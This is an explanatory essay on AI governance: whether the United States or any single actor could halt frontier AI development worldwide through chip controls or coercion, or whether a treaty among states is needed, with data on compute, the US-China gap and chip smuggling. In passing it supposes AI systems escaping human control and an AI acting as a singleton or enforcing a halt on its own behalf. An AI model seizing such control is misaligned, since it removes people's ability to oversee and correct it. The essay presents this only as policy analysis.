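# Whether one actor can stop AI progress elsewhere, and whether states must agree if none can

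## Background: what AI progress depends on and who controls it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy, science or military power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Superintelligence is more capable still, far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and several leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Researchers, officials and some heads of those companies fear what such systems could do if terrorists or armies used them, or if no one could control them. They have proposed regimes, which are the rules, institutions and means of enforcement that govern how people develop and use a technology.

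Every such proposal would bind only the people it covers, and someone else may build the same system. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict American rules would leave developers elsewhere free to build something dangerous to everybody. One actor, such as the United States government, could perhaps stop all the others. If none can, something else has to restrain them, and the most discussed option is an agreement among states. Much of the dispute depends on what it takes to build the most capable AI systems, who controls the inputs, and how far other developers are behind the leader.

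### The inputs

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Today's frontier systems are neural networks, which are programs containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights by running enormous amounts of text, code and practice problems through the network. This work requires compute, algorithms, data, skilled people and money.

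Compute is the processing power supplied by specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Algorithms are the methods for turning compute into ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) treats these two as the main drivers of progress. Each can partly substitute for the other. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train its Grok 4 model of July 2025, though it labels this estimate speculative. Four months later, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within about two points of Grok 4 on Epoch's capability scale after using less than a hundredth as much compute.

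Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, reaching the same capability would take about 11,000 chips two years from now and a single chip after about ten and a half years. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 chips after two years and a single chip in under three. Controlling chips can therefore control access to a given level of AI capability only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

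Good data can also save compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think, that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because its developers carefully pruned and selected its training data.

Barnett argues that only a fairly small group of researchers can advance the frontier of AI, which would make it hard for a government to recruit many of them into a secret project without anyone noticing. AI systems able to do the research themselves would remove that constraint.

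Money matters largely because chips are so expensive. Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Spending varies widely between developers. In 2025 the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### Training and inference

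Developers use chips for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which runs the model to answer a question or carry out a task. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few.

Training needs more chips than inference because the developer runs trillions of words through the network, repeatedly adjusting its weights, and must spread this work over a great many chips to finish within months. Inference runs one request through a network whose weights are fixed, so it needs little more than enough chips to hold those weights in memory. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as their unit of measurement, holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen would be enough, and newer chips hold more.

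Serving millions of customers still takes vast numbers of chips, and developers have found that models give better answers when they work longer on a problem, so capability also depends on the computing power used to run them. But training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, and this difference matters a great deal for control. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 100,000 of them cost roughly $3 billion, and they fill buildings that satellites can see. A government that wants to stop a model from being trained has a few large sites to watch, but stopping people from running an existing model could mean watching thousands of small ones.

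Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt superintelligence development, as does Scher's group. That aim is relevant to judging their policy conclusions. The contrast between training and inference does not depend on those conclusions, and Barnett takes it from other researchers' work.

### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei has a small but growing share.

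Making a chip requires lithography machines, which print the circuit's pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Japanese firms are important suppliers of other equipment and materials. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip in its fabrication plants.

The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it, to supply data fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC also does most of this work. Epoch AI tracks processor wafers, memory and packaging as the three critical components because a shortage of any one limits the output of finished chips.

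Finished chips go into data centres, most of which are American. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Several of these steps are chokepoints because they have so few suppliers that whoever controls the suppliers can cut others off. No state controls the whole chain. The United States is strongest in chip design and data centres, but it depends on Taiwan for fabrication, South Korea for most of the memory and the Netherlands for lithography, so it needs its allies' help to withhold chips.

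China is building its own chip supply chain, with Huawei as designer, SMIC as fabricator and CXMT as memory maker, but it lags far behind. Export controls by the United States and its allies keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Huawei is stuck with older manufacturing processes. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running list of the group's findings, puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute. Without foreign memory, the share could fall to about 1% by 2028. In that forecast, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte, which gives it about 100 times as much compute overall.

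### Who leads, and by how much

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba.

The United States has a wide lead in compute. An Epoch AI estimate, built from customs records and published in October 2026, puts 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, a figure that includes Chinese-made chips. Other estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%, partly because they measure different things. The low figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 and excludes smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total. Epoch AI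 reached the high figure in May 2025 by adding up known clusters. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

The lead in model quality is much narrower. Analysts usually measure it in months, counting back from a follower's new model to when the leader first had one as good. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses its own set of benchmarks, as in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in hacking skills, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports its results. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's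 Hardware) reports a newer figure from the software organisation Mozilla.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American models, many benchmarks | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier, many benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
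| AISI, in Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models against closed models, 70 narrow hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight against American frontier models | September 2026 | 4 months |

Four to eight months is a fair summary of the gap in 2026. Estimates vary partly because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public tests. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Estimates also depend on the method of comparison. An analyst can match the follower's model with the leader's model just above or just below it, or compare two trend lines, as the blogger scaling01 recommends in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. All of these figures exclude unreleased models.

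How Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website. But on the hardest tier of a benchmark of expert mathematics, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. British and American government testers also gave it 41 tasks in exploiting flaws in a web browser's engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. These results contradict the Axios headline. The commentator thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial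 score on Epoch's index placed the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

Gaps stated as percentages need more caution, because models with similar scores can still be months apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3%. On Epoch's scale, where the leading models already scored above 150 at the end of 2025, the four-month gap of early 2026 was just 8 points.

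Scher and colleagues roughly equate the gap between American and Chinese models with the time the United States would have if it stopped alone, and estimate that a pause might give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that the present gap is the wrong thing to measure. Part of China's capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. If this second part is large, Chinese progress would slow once American companies stopped releasing better models to copy, and six months would be too low an estimate. Nobody has yet established how large it is.

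### What a regime might try to do

How much AI development must be prevented elsewhere depends on the regime's purpose. If the regime only requires developers to test powerful models for safety before release, an outsider undermines it by building an untested model powerful enough to be dangerous, but not by building a weaker one. Fear of falling behind also threatens the regime indirectly, because it makes states reluctant to impose strict tests in the first place. CeSIA calls this a race to the bottom.

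A slowdown meant to give safety research time to catch up can work even if outsiders continue developing AI, provided that they stay behind, so it can last about as long as the lead does. If the United States slowed down alone, the slowdown could last months. If China joined, Scher and colleagues think the lead over the next closest developer would probably be a couple of years. They want a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Such a halt would have to cover every developer, because a single one anywhere that exceeded the limit would defeat it.

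A regime might permit powerful models but forbid people to use them to design biological weapons or automate AI research. These rules apply to inference, and a few chips are enough to run a finished model, so the regime would have to regulate far more owners of far smaller machines than it would to limit training. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, enforcement may be hopeless.

Sharing the benefits of AI is the least demanding aim. CeSIA mentions a global fund for AI development and transfers of technology to poorer countries. Such a scheme can work even if an outsider has a powerful model of its own. It is relevant to prevention mainly because a state with assured access to the benefits has less reason to build a rival system.

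These aims differ less in what they require. Barnett argues that a government that wants to halt AI development, slow it or steer it towards safer methods has to know who is training what, so it must be able to find and monitor large clusters of chips, both its own and its rivals'. Regimes that rely on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety practices, need much less monitoring but give much weaker assurance that nobody is cheating.

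## What it means to prevent progress elsewhere, and the argument that rests on it

The case that Scher and colleagues make for a worldwide halt draws on an argument that many proposals for governing AI rely on without stating all of it. It has three premises:

1. A regime fails if a capable developer outside it can build what it restrains.
2. Only two things can hold such developers back: one actor able to stop them all, or restraint that states share.
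3. No single actor has that ability, or will have it in time.

So an agreement among states is the minimum foundation for a regime that works.

The first premise is true of a worldwide halt but not of a fund for sharing the benefits of AI, so the rest of the argument concerns regimes that one determined outsider could ruin. The next four sections test the factual claim that no single actor can stop everyone, each against a different method: chip controls, secrecy, sabotage and force, and an unassailable lead. The section on the American nuclear monopoly tests the claim against history. "Whether an agreement among states is the only alternative" tests the second premise. The two sections after that cover whether states have reason to agree and what the smallest workable agreement would contain.

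The conclusion is that the regime needs an agreement to succeed, but an agreement might not be sufficient, because members could cheat or a state with enough chips could stay out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether anyone could verify such an agreement and whether states would accept the monitoring that verification requires.

Even if every government complied, that might not be enough. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Nihilists and extortionists would then have destroyed cities even if every government had banned the bomb. A technology that easy to use calls for intensive policing inside countries as well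 as cooperation between them. AI is nowhere near that point, but algorithmic progress moves it closer each year.

An agreement can also be necessary but impossible to reach. If all three premises are true and states cannot agree, no regime of this kind will work.

### What counts as prevention

Preventing progress elsewhere means keeping every outside developer below a stated level of capability for as long as the regime needs. Call these developers rivals. Rival i would reach the dangerous level after Tᵢ years if nobody interfered. Interference delays it by Dᵢ years, and the regime needs S years. Prevention then requires

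min (Tᵢ + Dᵢ) ≥ S

where the minimum is taken over all rivals. Only the earliest arrival matters. Holding nine rivals back for thirty years achieves nothing if the tenth gets there in three.

We can apply this test using the estimates of Scher and colleagues that the nearest Chinese company would take about six months to catch up and the next developer a couple of years. Suppose, for simplicity, that the regime forbids anything beyond today's frontier, so that catching up is enough to break it.

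| Rival | Arrival without interference | Delay needed for a 10-year halt | Delay needed for a 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest Chinese company | 0.5 years | 9.5 years | 19.5 years |
| Next developer after China | 2 years | 8 years | 18 years |

Now suppose the United States sets Chinese companies back by five years and does nothing about anyone else. The Chinese companies arrive after five and a half years, but the next developer still arrives after two, so the halt lasts two years. Only the first eighteen months of the delay imposed on China lengthen the halt. An agreement with China would have produced the same two-year halt by removing China as a rival.

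These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because the dangerous level probably lies above today's frontier. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how long developers would take to reach it. If every developer needed another three years, the arrivals would come after 3.5 and 5 years, and a ten-year halt would require delaying them by 6.5 and 5 years. That unknown time could easily matter more than the two figures they estimate.

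In another respect, the figures are too optimistic because they are based on a fixed list of rivals, and that list grows as training gets cheaper. A long halt has to slow research as well as limit the number of chips, or there will be far more rivals at the end than at the start.

Several other policies resemble prevention but achieve less. Any positive value of Dᵢ is a delay, which can be worth having if somebody uses the time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a plan in which the United States halts first and uses its lead to negotiate an international halt. They expect a halt by the United States alone to break down eventually because other countries would continue to advance. But it would give some time, and the sacrifice involved might convince other governments that the United States takes the danger seriously. The plan needs a lead long enough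 for the negotiation. If the lead is small, they write, the United States and China would probably have to stop at the same time.

A deterred rival could still build the system but holds back because it expects sabotage, sanctions or war if it tries. Deterrence works only while the rival believes the threat, so a change of government or a better-hidden data centre can end a delay that looks permanent. Barnett and Scher think mutual threats of sabotage could be stable only while states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects.

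Outpacing a rival does not slow the rival down. If the United States would reach the dangerous level in two years and China in four, a faster American programme either leaves the Chinese date unchanged or brings it forward by giving Chinese companies better models to copy. A lead prevents progress elsewhere only if the leader uses it to gain the means of stopping others, such as what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

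Governments can also offer rivals benefits in return for holding back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a bargain that would at least weaken the motive to race. Before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, the United States and China promise that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each side should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Both options give the same share on average, so this preference assumes that a government values the first fifth more than the last, which seems right for any government that wants to survive. But once one side has won, it will no longer have any reason to keep its promise. Such offers need the rival's consent and some assurance that both sides will keep their word, so they count as agreements rather than as one actor stopping another.

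### One rival and several

A strategy that is likely to stop any one rival can be much less likely to stop them all. Suppose an actor has a 90% chance of stopping each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent. Its chance of stopping all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To have a 90% chance of stopping all five, it would need about a 98% chance against each.

Real rivals are not independent. All five may need chips from TSMC, in which case one measure could stop them together, and the chance of stopping all five could rise as high as 90%. This is much of the appeal of chip controls. But dependence can also lower the chance, because spies and saboteurs assigned to one country are not working on another. If the failures never coincide, the chance falls to 50%.

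The risk compounds over time in the same way. An actor with a 90% chance of stopping all its rivals in any given year has a 59% chance of stopping them for five years in a row and a 12% chance of stopping them for twenty.

Additional rivals also affect how carefully everyone works. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. They found that at equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its own level of caution, extra teams and extra enmity between them can increase the danger. A government that stopped four rivals out of five could therefore reduce the danger, even if it failed to prevent the dangerous system from being built.

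### Who the single actor might be

The single actor could be a company, a state, a bloc of states or an AI system, and these actors would have very different powers.

A company controls its own models and, in a few cases, a step in the supply chain. ASML, for example, could in principle refuse to sell its most advanced lithography machines to anyone. But a company cannot arrest smugglers or inspect a foreign data centre, and its own government can overrule it. A company can outpace its rivals by itself, but to stop them it would need the powers of a state, or an AI system that gave it comparable powers.

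A state can try to prevent AI progress elsewhere by banning exports, stealing secrets, sabotaging facilities or threatening war. In one of Barnett and Scher's scenarios, the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then establishes control over AI development worldwide. For this to work, they say, the United States would have to keep its lead, avoid a war, turn better AI into decisive power over other countries and keep control of the systems it had built. A government that prevents progress everywhere else can still continue its own, so a halt also depends on its willingness to stop.

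A bloc of the United States and its chip-making allies is the most plausible candidate for withholding chips, but it complicates the argument because the bloc itself depends on agreements among its members. If it succeeded, a few states would have agreed among themselves and imposed the result on the rest. Scher and colleagues' proposal is partly similar, since they believe that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work. Most serious proposals therefore fall somewhere between action by one actor and an agreement among states.

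An AI system might enforce a halt, either on a government's behalf or its own. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules and go slowly from then on. But a system able to police all other AI development would probably exceed whatever limit the halt had set, so its builders would first have to run the risk that the halt was meant to avoid.

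### Goods that one country can supply and goods that need every country

Economists study this kind of problem as one of global public goods. Every country benefits from such a good whether or not it helped pay for it, and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, and there is no world government to compel it to contribute. In the first chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett classifies these goods by how many countries it takes to supply them.

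For a "best shot" good, one country's efforts are enough. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and the whole world now uses them. For a "summation" good, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the result depends on the total, wherever the cuts take place. A "weakest link" good depends on whichever country does least. Every country had to eliminate smallpox, because a single failure would have let the disease survive. A halt to superintelligence is also a weakest link good, which is why the test for prevention contains a minimum.

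Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, adds goods that countries supply through mutual restraint, meaning that they refrain from doing something. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces the book's classification and applies it to superintelligence. Asteroid defence needs only a single best effort, and goods of this kind do not normally require an enforced agreement. Nuclear non-proliferation needs mutual restraint, which is hard to enforce. AI Impacts classes the technical work of making superintelligence safe with asteroid defence, since one country could do it for everyone. It classes refraining from seizing the benefits of superintelligence with non-proliferation, and concludes that avoiding a race will also take mutual restraint.

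This division seems right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so a country that solved the safety problem would have good reason to share the solution. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a developer in a hurry could still ignore a published safety method.

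In Barrett's terms, someone who denies the third premise thinks that one country can turn mutual restraint into a best shot good by forcing all the others to refrain. Smallpox eradication suggests how hard it is to supply a good that depends on everyone, even when nobody objects. International assistance for eradication came to about $100 million and the benefit to the world was $1.35 billion a year, according to figures in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods volume. Barrett reports that the campaign still nearly failed, because some poor countries could not afford their part and voluntary contributions from rich ones were miserly.

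Smallpox eradication also had an advantage that stopping AI lacks. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong incentive to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last country free to build superintelligence would have no competitors, which a government that believed it could control the result would find very tempting.

Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, complains that Barrett stretches the idea of a public good to cover things that many people do not want, such as a ban on genetic enhancement. It would be easy to make the same mistake about a halt to superintelligence development. A halt is a public good only if it makes every country better off, and a government that expects superintelligence to be obedient and to cure its citizens' diseases will count a halt as a loss. Sorting goods by how countries supply them cannot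 settle the disagreement over whether a halt is a benefit.

The classification exposes a gap between the second premise and the conclusion. Barrett lists norms and customary law, as well as treaties, among the ways to achieve mutual restraint, and AI Impacts cites the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which no state has broken since 1945. Shared restraint can therefore exist without a signed agreement. It is doubtful, however, that a taboo would be enough for AI. Everyone would know within hours if a nuclear weapon destroyed a city, but a government could train a forbidden model in a data centre without any visible event. Other states would have to trust it to hold back or demand inspections.

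### From the singleton to the rival AI deployment problem

The choice between one dominant actor and shared restraint predates today's AI industry. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, or even a moral code that had spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another.

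These share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, so the concept covers both possibilities in the second premise. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up, and that a singleton created beforehand might distribute the benefits more equally.

He also explained why success might be worse than failure. When one state goes badly wrong, others can overtake it, intervene, or take in the people who leave. Under a bad singleton, nobody could intervene and people would have nowhere to go. The danger is greatest when one government imposes its control, but any agreement strong enough to bind every state for decades would carry some of the same risk. Barnett and Scher, who favour an agreed halt, rate the risk of permanent bad government as high for the US National Project and moderate for their own plan.

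Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed the common objection that regulating AI must fail because jurisdictions compete. Those who raised it sometimes cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman examined how far the comparison holds, and his 2011 paper with Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that controlling AI would be harder. They have more to gain because deterrence makes one more nuclear power tolerable, whereas an intelligence explosion (rapid progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI) would put every state at risk from an accident or from the winner's dominance.

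Shulman and Armstrong gave two reasons why control would be harder. The first was that AI research needs no rare material, only skilled people and computers, so verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring. This reason now looks weak, at least for now, because frontier training turned out to need specialised chips, which are a rough counterpart to enriched uranium. The second reason, which still holds, was that the world can punish a state after it breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to ignore the punishment. Inspectors would have to catch it before it finished, so they would need to know its breakout time, which is how long a state would take to carry out the forbidden activity once it decided to cheat.

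The rival AI deployment problem is the same choice from the position of a worried government. Suppose the government has convincing evidence of a more than 75% chance that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. It can acquiesce, which avoids a conflict but lets the rival decide how careful to be and what to use the system for. It can seek an agreement before deployment, perhaps one that forbids deployment until the system has passed safety tests and that limits its uses. Or it can coerce the rival with sanctions, cyberattacks or threats of force. Coercion doesn't require anyone's consent, but it may start a war, and it is more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it.

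The three premises omit acquiescence because they concern what a successful regime requires, and a government that acquiesces has given up on having such a regime. Great powers sometimes give up more than anyone expected. Between 1989 and 1991, the Soviet Union accepted the loss of its empire, and then its own dissolution, without a major war.

Comparing the three responses supports a more modest conclusion than the argument from necessity, and one that does not need the premise that no single actor can succeed. An agreement may be the least bad option even for a state that could stop its rivals by force, because that state might still judge the risk of war too high. But this depends on the resources each option takes, its risks and its chance of success. If sabotage took few resources and carried little risk, or if no inspector could tell whether a rival was keeping its promises, a government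 might reasonably choose coercion instead.

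## Withholding chips and chip-making tools

The United States has spent four years trying to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. It wanted to slow Chinese developers rather than enforce a worldwide halt, but the results show how much a bloc that controls the chip supply can deny a determined rival.

### How a chokepoint becomes power

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic in the networks that carry money, goods and information, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. They call using either power to coerce another state weaponized interdependence. In their view, these networks are too lopsided to fit what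 many scholars of international relations used to argue, that trade makes countries depend on one another, so a country that cuts off a partner also hurts itself.

One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. The United States and its allies can cut a country off from SWIFT if they agree to do so. On the internet, the United States can collect information without any ally's consent, but it lacks the domestic institutions to order companies to cut a country off.

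Control of a hub gives a state power only if suppliers are few, and Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities that a buyer can get from many sellers. Buyers must also have no substitute and no quick way to make one. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that served international trade, including undersea cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. When the hubs are in several countries, as they are for chips, governments must act together. The controlling state must also be able to detect evasion, because a buyer who can get the goods through a middleman loses only some money.

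AI chips have few suppliers, but allies have supported the controls grudgingly. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Commerce Department claims authority over chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so it can give orders to a Taiwanese manufacturer. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst and critic of the controls, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls drew Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will. Both countries were still resisting parts of the controls when he wrote in mid-2025.

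### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, but general controls on AI chips began in October 2022. Four sources cover the main steps since then: Triolo's essay, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), and law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

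| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment for China | The Cairo Review |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits and a wider scope | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | Controls on more chip-making tools and many more Chinese companies | The Cairo Review |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Morrison Foerster |
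| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits | Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | Announcement that the government will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction | Epoch AI |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 | Institute for Progress |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies | Morrison Foerster |

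The US government tightened its policy, loosened it and tightened it again within two years. Before the April 2025 restriction, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI estimates had the processing power of about 220,000 Nvidia H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so a million H200s would supply more compute than all the AI chips Huawei will make this year.

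After Washington lifted the H20 restriction, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes H200 shipments as stalled while the Chinese government promoted domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company's share of China's AI chip market fell to zero. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's own choice, which makes it harder to tell how much of the shortage American policy caused.

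The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with a different way around the controls. A Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian or Thai data centre legally, without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from avoiding the limits on shipping chips this way. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo.

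The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between data centres it has linked. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a licence, unless the buyer is American.

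The rule works only if suppliers know who the final customer is, and a customer can hide behind a shell company. It also depends on large training runs needing chips that sit close together. Barnett warns that better distributed training, which spreads one run over many small clusters, could let developers train dangerous models on clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

### Chips that reach Chinese developers anyway

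Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates. The first, about 530,000, adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations reported missing from legal supply chains, adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, is based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sold.

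Alleged cases alone account for nearly 300,000, and two cases make up most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. The courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

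Epoch AI's range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. Its median assumption, that investigators detect about a quarter, is based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar, but they provide less confirmation than they seem to because the estimates aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that report to reach its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI used part of the report for its grey-market estimate.

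Trade records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one of them, universities and research institutes buy the chips directly.

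660,000 H100-equivalents is only about 3% of the world's stock, but it is roughly what xAI had at the time. It would be enough for several of the largest training runs if one developer could gather the chips in one place. The chips appear to be scattered among many buyers, which is probably the main reason smuggling has not closed the gap. But a government trying to prevent a dangerous model should worry less about a rival's share of world compute than about whether any single rival can assemble enough for one run.

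That figure does not include rented chips. In a social media post in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300, a chip the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and of using others in Thailand. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he thought the company had probably trained its models on them. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

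Chinese developers' accounts of what they lack support the view that rented chips matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Moonshot's plans, that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. If each new Moonshot model still came out four months behind the frontier, the company would be sixteen months behind just before its next release, instead of ten. Zhipu had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in November. One source said that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, and also blamed American companies' defences against distillation.

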